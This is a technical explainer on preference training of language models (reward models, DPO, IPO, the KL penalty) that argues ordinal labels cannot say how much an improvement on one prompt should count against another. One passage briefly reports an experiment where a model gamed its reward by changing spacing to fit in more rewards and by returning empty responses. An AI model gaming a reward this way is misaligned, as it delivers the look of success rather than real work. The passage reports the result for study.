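# Weighing improvements across prompts in preference data, and what ordinal labels leave out

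## Preference labels and how models are trained on them

Preference data are records of which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. A prompt is the input a user gives to a language model. Developers train a model on these records after it has learned to predict text and to imitate good answers, to make its responses more helpful, accurate or safe. This practice is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although one of its two common forms involves no reinforcement learning. Each record concerns a single prompt, but training changes a model's behaviour on many prompts at once. Anyone who trains on a large collection of records therefore also sets, knowingly or not, how much an improvement on one prompt counts relative to an improvement on another. That weighting depends on what the labels contain and how the training uses them.

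### One record, from prompt to dataset

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen while on a blood thinner. The developer samples two responses to this prompt from a model. They differ because the model draws its words at random from a probability distribution. One response warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist. The other says the two drugs are safe together. An annotator, a person hired to judge responses, reads both and picks the first. This choice is a preference label. The developer stores it in the dataset as a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response ($w$ for winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one ($l$ for loser).

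Real datasets contain many thousands of such entries. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set for some of its experiments. That set has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses with the preferred one marked.

The triple doesn't record how much better the preferred response was. It has the same form whether the annotator saw at once that the reassuring answer could put someone in hospital or wavered between two answers of nearly equal merit. It also doesn't record how good either response was. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that both responses may have been good, both may have been poor, or one may have been good and the other poor.

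### Ordinal and cardinal labels

The label in the triple is ordinal, meaning it records only the order of the responses. A cardinal label also records how much better one response is than the other, on a scale whose differences can be compared and added.

In a foot race, the finishing order is ordinal and the finishing times are cardinal. The order may be enough for a single race, but it can mislead over two. If Ana beats Ben by one second on Saturday and Ben beats Ana by four minutes on Sunday, the orders show one win each, while the times show that Ben was faster overall by 3 minutes 59 seconds.

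A numerical label is not necessarily cardinal in this sense. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) observe in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that, on a scale from 1 to 5, a response rated 1 is not meaningfully one fifth as good as a response rated 5. A preprint survey, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), uses "cardinal" more loosely, for any absolute rating of a response, including verbal grades from poor to good. Such ratings meet the stricter definition only if a step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a step from 4 to 5.

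### Why comparisons became the standard

The same survey describes the choice between two responses as the most common form of feedback in RLHF. In an influential precedent, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgments to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and marked which they preferred, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. They could also mark the clips as equally good or impossible to compare, and the researchers left out the pairs marked impossible to compare. With 700 judgments per robot task, the agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the task's true reward.

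Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks, though their main text doesn't quantify the difference. Later experience also favours comparisons. According to the 2026 survey, annotators giving ratings commonly use the scale inconsistently, crowd towards its middle, and are influenced by the order in which they see things. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert argues for collecting preferences on the grounds that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

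Christiano and colleagues had mixed results on whether comparisons are also better to train on. In one experiment they replaced the human with a program that supplied the true total reward of each clip, and fitted their model to those totals instead of to comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither method was consistently better. They said that reducing the rewards this way would not suit the robot tasks, where the relative sizes of the rewards mattered for learning.

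So the original case for comparisons rested largely on what people can supply reliably. It did not show that magnitudes are useless to the learner, and the remark about the robots suggests that some tasks need them. Yet Lambert reports that almost everyone now trains on pairs reduced to chosen and rejected, even when the annotator gave a graded answer.

### Training with a reward model

In the older of the two methods, the developer first trains a reward model, a network that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score $r(x, y)$, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

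Nobody has told the reward model what the scores should be, so it needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. They also adjust the rule by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the gap is very large.

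Training then looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. That amounts to minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss over the $N$ records in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r_\phi(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

The symbol $\phi$ stands for the adjustable weights of the reward model, $i$ numbers the records, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If the reward model scores the warning in the ibuprofen record at 1.5 and the reassurance at 0.5, the difference is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is 0.731, and the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.313, and if they were equal, it would be 0.693.

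In the second stage the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. A limit is necessary here. The reward model has learned from responses of a certain kind and may score very different ones badly, and an unchecked language model can collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. The developer therefore adds a KL penalty, a cost on moving away from the reference model, which is the model from which preference training starts. The objective is

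$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, over prompts in the outer bracket and over responses from the model being trained in the inner one. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over those responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses to the prompt, and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

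If the language model could set its probabilities on every prompt freely, the best solution would have a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective shows why $\pi^*$ is the optimum. For each prompt, the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The trained model $\pi_\theta$ appears only in the second term, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$.

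For the ibuprofen prompt, pretend that the warning and the reassurance are the only possible responses, that the reference model gives each of them half the time, and that $\beta$ is 1. The formula gives the warning a probability of 0.731. A model with that probability earns an average score of 1.231 and pays a penalty of 0.111, which leaves 1.120. Staying at the reference model would leave 1.000. Always giving the warning would leave only 0.807, because the penalty grows faster than the score. (A real network cannot set each prompt's probabilities separately, which is how improvements on different prompts come to compete.)

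### Training in one step with DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), turns the closed-form solution around. Instead of computing the best model from the scores, it reads off the scores for which a given model would be the best:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

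The Bradley–Terry loss contains only the difference between two scores on one prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and with it goes the one quantity that would have been expensive to compute. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

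All the symbols are as before. The developer minimizes this loss directly over the weights of the language model, on the same stored triples.

At the start of training the language model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on the ibuprofen pair is 0.693. Suppose training then raises the probability of the warning from 0.5 to 0.731 and lowers that of the reassurance from 0.5 to 0.269. The two logarithms are now 0.380 and −0.620. With $\beta = 1$ their difference counts as a score difference of 1, and the loss is 0.313, the same as the reward model's loss on this pair. Rafailov and colleagues mostly set $\beta$ to 0.1 in their experiments. The same shift in probabilities then counts as a score difference of only 0.1. The loss is still 0.644, and training can lower it by moving the model further from its starting point.

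DPO and the two-stage method have the same target model if the Bradley–Terry rule holds and the network can represent the closed-form solution. Viano and colleagues note that the derivation of the DPO loss needs the second condition.

### Shifting scores and stretching them

Adding 10 points to both scores on the ibuprofen prompt raises them to 11.5 and 10.5, but the difference is still 1 and the Bradley–Terry loss is still 0.313. In the closed-form solution, the extra points multiply every term on the prompt, including $Z(x)$, by the same factor, so the warning keeps its probability of 0.731. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any two sets of scores that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same choices and the same best model. Developers who use reward models can therefore centre the scores at zero without harm. DPO fixes the constant, because exactly one member of each such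 family of scores can take the form $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

Multiplying the scores does change the result. Doubling both, to 3 and 1, raises the difference to 2. The Bradley–Terry chance of choosing the warning rises to 88%, the loss on the pair falls to 0.127, and the best model gives the warning with probability 0.881 instead of 0.731. DPO defines the score difference in terms of the model's probabilities, so doubling the difference requires the same move to 0.881. Doubling the scores on one prompt has the same effect on the best model as halving $\beta$ for that prompt alone, which lets the model move further from the reference model there for the same penalty.

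If the developer had doubled the scores on every prompt, doubling $\beta$ would undo the change. No single value of $\beta$ can undo a change to the scores on only one prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove a corresponding result for ranking whole models by their total expected score, ignoring the KL penalty. Two sets of scores rank all models the same way exactly when one can be turned into the other by multiplying every score by the same positive factor and then adding a constant for each prompt. The size of score differences on one prompt relative to another therefore affects how models rank, and a training method that gets it wrong can favour the wrong model.

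The dataset that contains the ibuprofen record also contains records of much smaller improvements. In one, the chosen response is a birthday message without the spelling mistake in the rejected one. In another, it is an email that reads a little more smoothly. For a similar case, Whitfill and Slocum assign illustrative values of 100 to removing a dangerous medical error and 0.2 to each of two small improvements in spelling or style. The dataset stores all three records as triples of the same form, each counting as one win. What can a developer learn from such labels about how much an improvement on one prompt should count against an improvement on another?

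## Why improvements on different prompts compete

The relative weight of two improvements matters only if developers must sometimes give up one to get the other. A developer who could correct the ibuprofen answer, the birthday message and the email all at once would not need to know how much each correction matters. But all three depend on the same network, and developers limit how far training may move it from the reference model.

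### Six improvements and their worth

The pairs below would all enter a preference dataset in the same form.

| Improvement | Prompt | Rejected response | Chosen response | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice corrected | Is ibuprofen safe with my blood thinner? | Says the two are safe together | Warns of bleeding and refers the user to a doctor or pharmacist | May avoid a stay in hospital |
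| Wrong date corrected | When did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1991 | 1989 | Avoids an error in a school essay |
| Missing answer supplied | What are some common data structures? | "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message | Explains arrays, linked lists and stacks | Gets an answer instead of none |
| Needless refusal removed | How do I kill a frozen Python process? | Declines to help with killing | Gives the command | Saves a few minutes of searching |
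| Spelling slip fixed | Write a birthday message for my sister. | "Happy brithday" | "Happy birthday" | Avoids retyping a word |
| Tone polished | Write an email moving our meeting to Friday. | Clear but a little stiff | Same content, reads more smoothly | Sends a slightly better email |

The data-structures pair comes from a real dataset, for which Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers for their willingness to pay, the most a person would give to get the better response instead of the worse one. The recorded value for this pair was 6.34. Another prompt in the dataset asks what people mean by the "nuclear family". Both responses were accurate, and the preferred one was more formal and informative. Its value was 0.13, about a fiftieth as much. Whitfill and Slocum drew one pair at random from the high values and the other from the low ones, so the two pairs show the spread of the data, not a typical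 pair.

Two improvements of the same kind can also differ in worth. Correcting a wrong deadline for appealing a court ruling may keep someone from losing the case, which matters more than the one mark a pupil may lose over a wrong date for the Berlin Wall.

### The running example

Whitfill and Slocum compare two models, and their comparison applies to the three records about ibuprofen, the birthday message and the email. Model A corrects the medical error and leaves the other two responses unchanged. Model B improves those two responses but leaves the medical error in place.

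| Prompt | Worth of the improvement | Gain from Model A | Gain from Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Birthday message | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Email | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 100 | 0.4 |

Model B gives the better response on two prompts out of three, yet Model A brings 250 times the benefit. It would take 500 improvements the size of a spelling fix to match the one medical correction. This arithmetic assumes that gains on different prompts can be added. Someone who thinks no number of spelling fixes can outweigh a medical danger would reject that assumption and favour Model A even more strongly. The values represent the developer's preferences, so the example doesn't depend on disagreement among users.

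### The feasible set, and when order is enough

A third model with all three improvements would beat both A and B, so the example matters only if training cannot produce such a model. Whitfill and Slocum use the term "feasible set" for the models that training can produce. They interpret it as the models that the network's weights can represent and that stay close enough to the pretrained model.

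Suppose the feasible set contained a model that gave the best response to every prompt, and there were no penalty for distance from the reference model. That model would bring the largest possible gain on each prompt, and so the largest total gain whatever positive weights the developer put on the prompts. The developer could identify it just by knowing the best response to each prompt, which ordinal labels can provide. If the feasible set has no such model, the best available model can depend on the weights, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method relying on order alone picks the best one in every case.

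How close practice comes to this favourable case depends on how much the shared network and the limit on distance get in the way.

### One set of weights for all prompts

Training changes weights that affect responses to many prompts, so a habit learned on some prompts can spread to others where it does harm.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found a trade-off between tone and factual accuracy. They took responses from real conversations, rewrote them in a warmer style while aiming to keep the content, and trained five language models to imitate the result. On four sets of questions with checkable answers, the models' error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. Three of the models also went through the same training with responses rewritten in a cold, concise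 style. Their error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than before, so a change of style doesn't always reduce accuracy. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. These models learned by imitation and not from preference pairs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to DPO. Still, a developer who rewards a warmer tone on harmless prompts has reason to check whether accuracy has fallen on medical ones.

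Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, give a precise account of how one prompt affects another. They study mathematics and programming tasks where a program checks each answer. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the chance that a model with weights $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ correctly. The gradient $\nabla p_\theta(x)$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that chance fastest. A step of size $\eta$ in this direction changes the chance of success on another prompt $x'$ by approximately

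$$\eta\,\big\langle \nabla p_\theta(x'),\, \nabla p_\theta(x)\big\rangle .$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is found by multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results. If it is negative, improving performance on one prompt tends to worsen performance on the other. Barakat and colleagues call this negative interference.

Imagine a network with only two weights. The gradient of the chance of a good answer is $(0.3, 0.1)$ for the ibuprofen prompt and $(-0.2, 0.4)$ for the birthday message, and their inner product is $-0.06 + 0.04 = -0.02$. Adding 0.5 times the ibuprofen gradient to the weights raises the chance of a good answer on that prompt by about 0.05 and lowers it on the birthday message by about 0.01. Adding 0.5 times the sum of the two gradients, $(0.1, 0.5)$, raises the chances by about 0.04 and 0.09, but moves the weights further.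 So two prompts can interfere negatively and still both be improved, unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With thousands of prompts, there may be no direction that improves them all, even if no two gradients are exactly opposed.

An experiment by Barakat and colleagues shows how much the relative weights can matter. They trained a small mathematics model to raise the chance that at least one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds. On any single problem, this goal pushes the model's parameters in the same direction as raising the chance of success at the first attempt. The two goals differ only in how much each problem counts. Under the eight-attempt goal, a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ gets the weight $8(1-p)^7$, which is 3.83 for a problem solved 10% of the time and 0.06 for one solved half the time. After 500 training steps, success within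 eight attempts had risen by 1.65 percentage points on 500 held-out problems, and success at the first attempt had fallen by 2.40 points, averaged over five runs. By then the gradients of the two goals, each averaged over all the problems, pointed in partly opposite directions. This conflict came entirely from the weights, since the goals agreed on every individual problem.

The evidence for preference pairs is more mixed. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a DPO step on a single pair had a negligible effect on unrelated responses, but that with many pairs, training on one pair also changed the probabilities of responses with related meanings in others. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) found no interference when it trained a model with DPO on one objective and then another using UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated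 for several qualities. The gradients for the two objectives were nearly perpendicular, and both objectives improved. The strength of competition between improvements therefore depends on the data, and a developer can measure it.

Improvements compete more directly when the labels reward opposite things. For example, an annotator may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) examines pairs whose preferred response scores worse on a separate measure, such as correctness or safety. Standard DPO treats these pairs like any others. For small enough updates, they tend to worsen the model's score on that measure, while the remaining pairs tend to improve it. The net change depends on the balance of these effects.

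Clean labels do not remove the problem if the network is too limited to represent the true scores. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with one prompt, three responses and a single adjustable weight $\theta$. The responses have true scores of 2, 3 and 1, and the model gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Increasing $\theta$ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. If almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them. With $\beta = 2$, $\theta$ settles near 0.5, which lowers the best response's probability from 33% to 19% and the average true score from 2 to 1.88. The example has only one prompt, but responses to different prompts can depend on a shared weight in the same way.

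### The KL penalty as a shared budget

Even a network that could set each prompt's probabilities separately would have to divide a limited amount of movement among the prompts. Developers could loosen the limit by lowering $\beta$, but that would risk moving the model to responses that the reward model scores inaccurately.

At a fixed $\beta$, the KL penalty grows in proportion to the distance from the starting model, and such a network would optimize each prompt independently. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the penalty is equivalent to a cap on that distance. Under a cap, any distance the model uses on one prompt is unavailable for the others, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight at which the model uses all of the allowed distance.

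Suppose two prompts each have two possible responses, which the reference model gives equally often. The closed-form solution then gives the better response a probability of $\sigma(\text{gap}/\beta)$, where the gap is the difference in score. With $\beta = 1$, the better response gets 88% if the gap is 2 and 55% if it is 0.2. But if the reward model learns a gap of 1 on both prompts, because its labels contain one win for each, both better responses get 73%, so the policy moves too little toward the large improvement and too much toward the small one.

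| Gaps used in training | $\beta$ | Better response, true gap 2 | Better response, true gap 0.2 | Distance used | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gaps | 1 | 88% | 55% | 0.333 | 0.77 |
| 1 on both prompts | 1 | 73% | 73% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| True gaps | 1.33 | 82% | 54% | 0.222 | 0.64 |

Distance here is the sum of the KL divergences on the two prompts, and benefit is the rise in average true score over the reference model, also summed across the prompts. With $\beta = 1$, the two solutions have different distances, so comparing their benefits directly would be unfair. Raising $\beta$ to 1.33 for the solution with true gaps reduces its distance to 0.222, matching the solution that treats the two improvements as equal. At that distance, the solution with true gaps has about a quarter more benefit.

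The distance an improvement requires has no fixed relation to its worth. Making the better response certain requires a distance of $\log 2$, or 0.693, on either prompt, though it gains 1 on the first and only 0.1 on the second. If the reference model gave the better response just 1% of the time, certainty would require $\log 100$, or 4.6. A vital correction that the reference model almost never produces can therefore be among the changes that require the most distance. Whether it deserves that much of the budget depends on the magnitude of the improvement.

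*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes an experiment in which a fixed budget of this kind ruled out particular changes. The experiment capped a language model's total KL divergence over an episode (one run of its task). With a cap of 20, the model learned to switch from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode, and to return empty responses. With a cap of 10, the budget was too small for the switch in spacing, and the model returned empty responses less reliably. The budget was shared across successive parts of one episode instead of different prompts, but it limited the combination of changes the model could make in the same way.

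Prompts share a budget only if the developer limits the average or total distance over all prompts, as the usual objective does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead caps the distance for each prompt separately, so distance left over on one prompt could not go to another. With two possible responses and a network free to set each prompt's probabilities, the best solution would move towards the better response as far as the cap allowed, whatever the size of the gap between them, so knowing their order would again be enough. With three or more possible responses to a prompt, the sizes of the gaps between them would matter too.

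### A DPO run in which some pairs got worse

To see whether such trade-offs occur in ordinary preference training, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell as expected, but 27% of the pairs had a higher loss than at the start, and the loss on some rose steadily throughout. They take this as a sign that DPO makes trade-offs between prompts without information about which ones are worth making.

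When DPO training starts from the reference model, every pair begins with a loss of 0.693. A higher loss means that the chosen response has become less likely relative to the rejected one. In other words, the trained model's implied scores ranked 27% of the pairs in the opposite order to their labels. Competition between prompts could produce such errors, but so could several other things.

Some of the labels may simply be wrong. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set. If every pair has a correct answer and labelers make independent mistakes at the same rate, that level of agreement implies that about 21% of labels are wrong. A model that learned the correct preference on every pair would show a higher loss on those 21% because it had learned correctly. The comparison is only suggestive, because Whitfill and Slocum don't state which preference data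 the tracked run used. Wrong labels in the training set also do harm. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes a version of DPO designed to withstand flipped labels. Even so, its bound on the estimation error is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the bound for ordinary DPO on clean labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of flipped labels. At a flip rate of 21%, that factor is about 1.7.

People may also disagree without anyone making a mistake. In experiments with conflicting preferences, *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that DPO increased the chosen response's lead in score on pairs reflecting the majority's taste. On the minority's pairs, the rejected response scored higher, and its lead kept growing. This is a trade-off between groups of people, not between improvements that one developer values differently.

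Finally, the tracked pairs came from a validation set, so some losses may have risen because the model failed to generalize from its training pairs. The sample is also small, with 100 pairs from one run, and sampling error from the choice of pairs alone gives a range of roughly 19% to 36%.

A sharper test would be to have several annotators relabel the worsened pairs, then train the starting model on only the correctly labelled ones. If the losses on those pairs fell but rose again once the other pairs were added, the other pairs would be responsible. For now, the mathematics experiment by Barakat and colleagues is stronger evidence of competition. A program checked the answers in that experiment, so annotators' mistakes or differences in taste cannot explain the decline.

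## How preference datasets weigh one improvement against another

Training on preference pairs gives every improvement a weight, even when the dataset doesn't record how large each improvement is. In that case, the weights depend on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains, the loss, and how the developer processed the labels before training. None of these depends on what an improvement is worth to the user.

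### Weights from the number of pairs

The Bradley–Terry and DPO losses both average over records, so each record has weight $1/N$. A dataset with ten style pairs and one medical pair therefore gives style ten times the weight of medicine. Duplicating a record doubles its weight relative to the others.

In an extreme case, a single adjustable weight $\theta$ controls the responses to all eleven prompts. The reference model gives each response half the time. Raising $\theta$ multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{\theta}$ on the ten style prompts, and multiplies the odds of the warning about ibuprofen by $e^{-\theta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss summed over the pairs is

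$$-10\log\sigma(\theta) - \log\sigma(-\theta),$$

which is lowest when $e^{\theta} = 10$. The model then gives the better-styled responses 91% of the time and the warning 9% of the time. With the values from the running example, 0.2 for each style improvement and 100 for the medical one, users gain 0.8 on style and lose 41 on the medical prompt. To weight the records by worth, the developer would have to include the medical record 500 times for each style record. The model would then give the warning 98% of the time.

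Ten preference pairs have exactly ten times the effect of one on a training update only if their gradients have the same direction and length. If ten gradients have equal length but are at right angles to each other, their sum is only about 3.2 times as long as one of them. Comparing the number of pairs therefore gives a rough estimate of their relative effect, which is more accurate when the pairs all reward the same habit, such as a smoother tone.

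The counts matter because improvements compete. Gopalan and colleagues prove that when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with true scores $r^*$, DPO picks, from the scores $r$ that the network can represent, those that minimize

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{x,y,y'} \,\|\, p^{\,r}_{x,y,y'}\big).$$

Here $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$, $p^*$ is the true chance that $y$ wins, $p^{\,r}$ is the chance that the scores $r$ imply, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two chances. If the network can represent the true scores, every term can reach zero and the counts don't affect the solution. Otherwise the counts determine which errors remain in the fitted model.

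In their example with three responses, uneven comparison counts lead DPO to make the best response less likely than at the start. With equal numbers of all three comparisons and the same true scores, network and $\beta$ of 2, DPO instead raises the best response's probability from 33% to 41% and the average true score from 2 to 2.08.

Often nobody chooses these counts with weights in mind, and some of them follow from how the developer samples responses. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), the analysis of IPO weights each pair of responses in the loss by the product of their sampling probabilities. When a model makes a serious error less often, the dataset therefore contains fewer pairs that correct it. For example, if a model gives the dangerous reassurance about ibuprofen 2% of the time, only about 4% of randomly drawn pairs will compare it with a safe answer.

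Other counts depend on how a study was designed. PRISM is a public dataset, collected in late 2023, in which people rated the answers of 21 language models. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a subset of 7,978 conversations, 61% of which concerned the participant's values or a controversial topic, because PRISM's design guided participants towards these subjects. Most prompts in this subset have up to four rated responses. A developer who turned the ratings into all possible pairs would get six pairs from a prompt with four responses and one from a prompt with two, giving the first prompt six times the weight.

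### The gradient factor in DPO

The loss adds a weight of its own, which changes during training. For one pair, let $z$ be the score difference that the model implies. It is $\beta$ times the difference between two log-ratios, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the chosen response and for the rejected one. The DPO loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$. Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$, which equals $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model does not change during training, so only the probabilities under $\pi_\theta$ contribute to the gradient of $z$. Multiplying the two derivatives gives

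$$\nabla_\theta\big(-\log\sigma(z)\big) = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and $\sigma(-z)$ scales the step in that direction.

| Implied score difference $z$ | Factor $\sigma(-z)$ |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
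| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 |

At the start of training the model equals the reference model, so $z$ is zero and the factor is 0.5 for every pair, including the ibuprofen correction and the birthday spelling. This holds even if the reference model gives the dangerous answer 99 times out of 100, because $z$ measures only movement away from the reference model.

As training proceeds, the factor falls on pairs that the model has already fitted and rises on pairs where it has moved the wrong way. Rafailov and colleagues consider this useful because a version of their loss without the factor could make the language model degenerate. But because the factor depends on fit, it can give a more important pair less weight. If the model learns the medical correction quickly and reaches a $z$ of 2, that pair's factor drops to 0.12. A spelling pair with $z$ still at 0.1 keeps a factor of 0.475,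 about four times as much. A pair with a wrong label can keep a factor near 1 for as long as the rest of the data keeps the model preferring the correct answer.

In the case with eleven pairs and one adjustable weight, the factor partly offsets the counts. By the end of training, each style pair has a factor of 0.09 and the medical pair has 0.91, so the ten style pairs together balance the medical pair. The model reaches this balance only when the probability of the warning has fallen to 9%, which is too late for the user. A small $\beta$ also delays the adjustment. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the better of two equally likely responses to 73% lowers the factor only from 0.5 to 0.475.

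The size of a pair's pull depends on the length of the bracket as well as on the factor. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which applies DPO to models that answer questions about images, treats the bracket's length within one part of the network as what makes a preference pair effective. Like the factor, the bracket depends on the responses and the network, but not on any record of how much the improvement is worth. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss has the same factor, with the difference between its two scores in place of $z$.

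Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that the average score difference can keep rising even as test loss gets worse. They trained two small models with DPO on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, split the pairs into thirds by influence, a measure of how closely a pair's gradient agrees with the average gradient on validation data, and continued training on each third separately. With the most influential third, the average score difference on 300 test pairs kept rising, while the test loss first fell and then rose. They attribute this to the model widening the difference on a small group of pairs, where widening it further barely lowers the loss, and narrowing it on many others.

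### IPO's constant target

With one label per pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as $z$ grows, so every pair has the same target, an infinite score difference. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show why this makes the KL penalty ineffective. If the data contain only wins for one response, the best model never gives the other, whatever the value of $\beta$. Data can be this one-sided by chance. If people prefer a response 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it in about half of cases, and with a single label, one response always has no wins.

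Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Let $h = z/\beta$ be the difference between the two log-ratios. In IPO's basic form, each pair enters once in each order. With the winner first, the target for $h$ is $1/\beta$. With the loser first, the difference is $-h$ and the target is 0. Adding the two squares gives

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big)^2 + h^2 = 2\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

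IPO's target is finite, but it is $1/(2\beta)$ for every pair. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives each response half the time, meeting the target raises both the ibuprofen warning and the correctly spelled birthday message to 62%, even though the first corrects a dangerous error and the second only a typo.

The target is also relative to the reference model, which matters for corrections that the reference model rarely produces. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the rejected response more often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target for $h$ is 5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response by about 148. If the reference model gave the dangerous reassurance 200 times as often as the warning, a perfectly fitted model would still give the reassurance more often, 57% to 43%.

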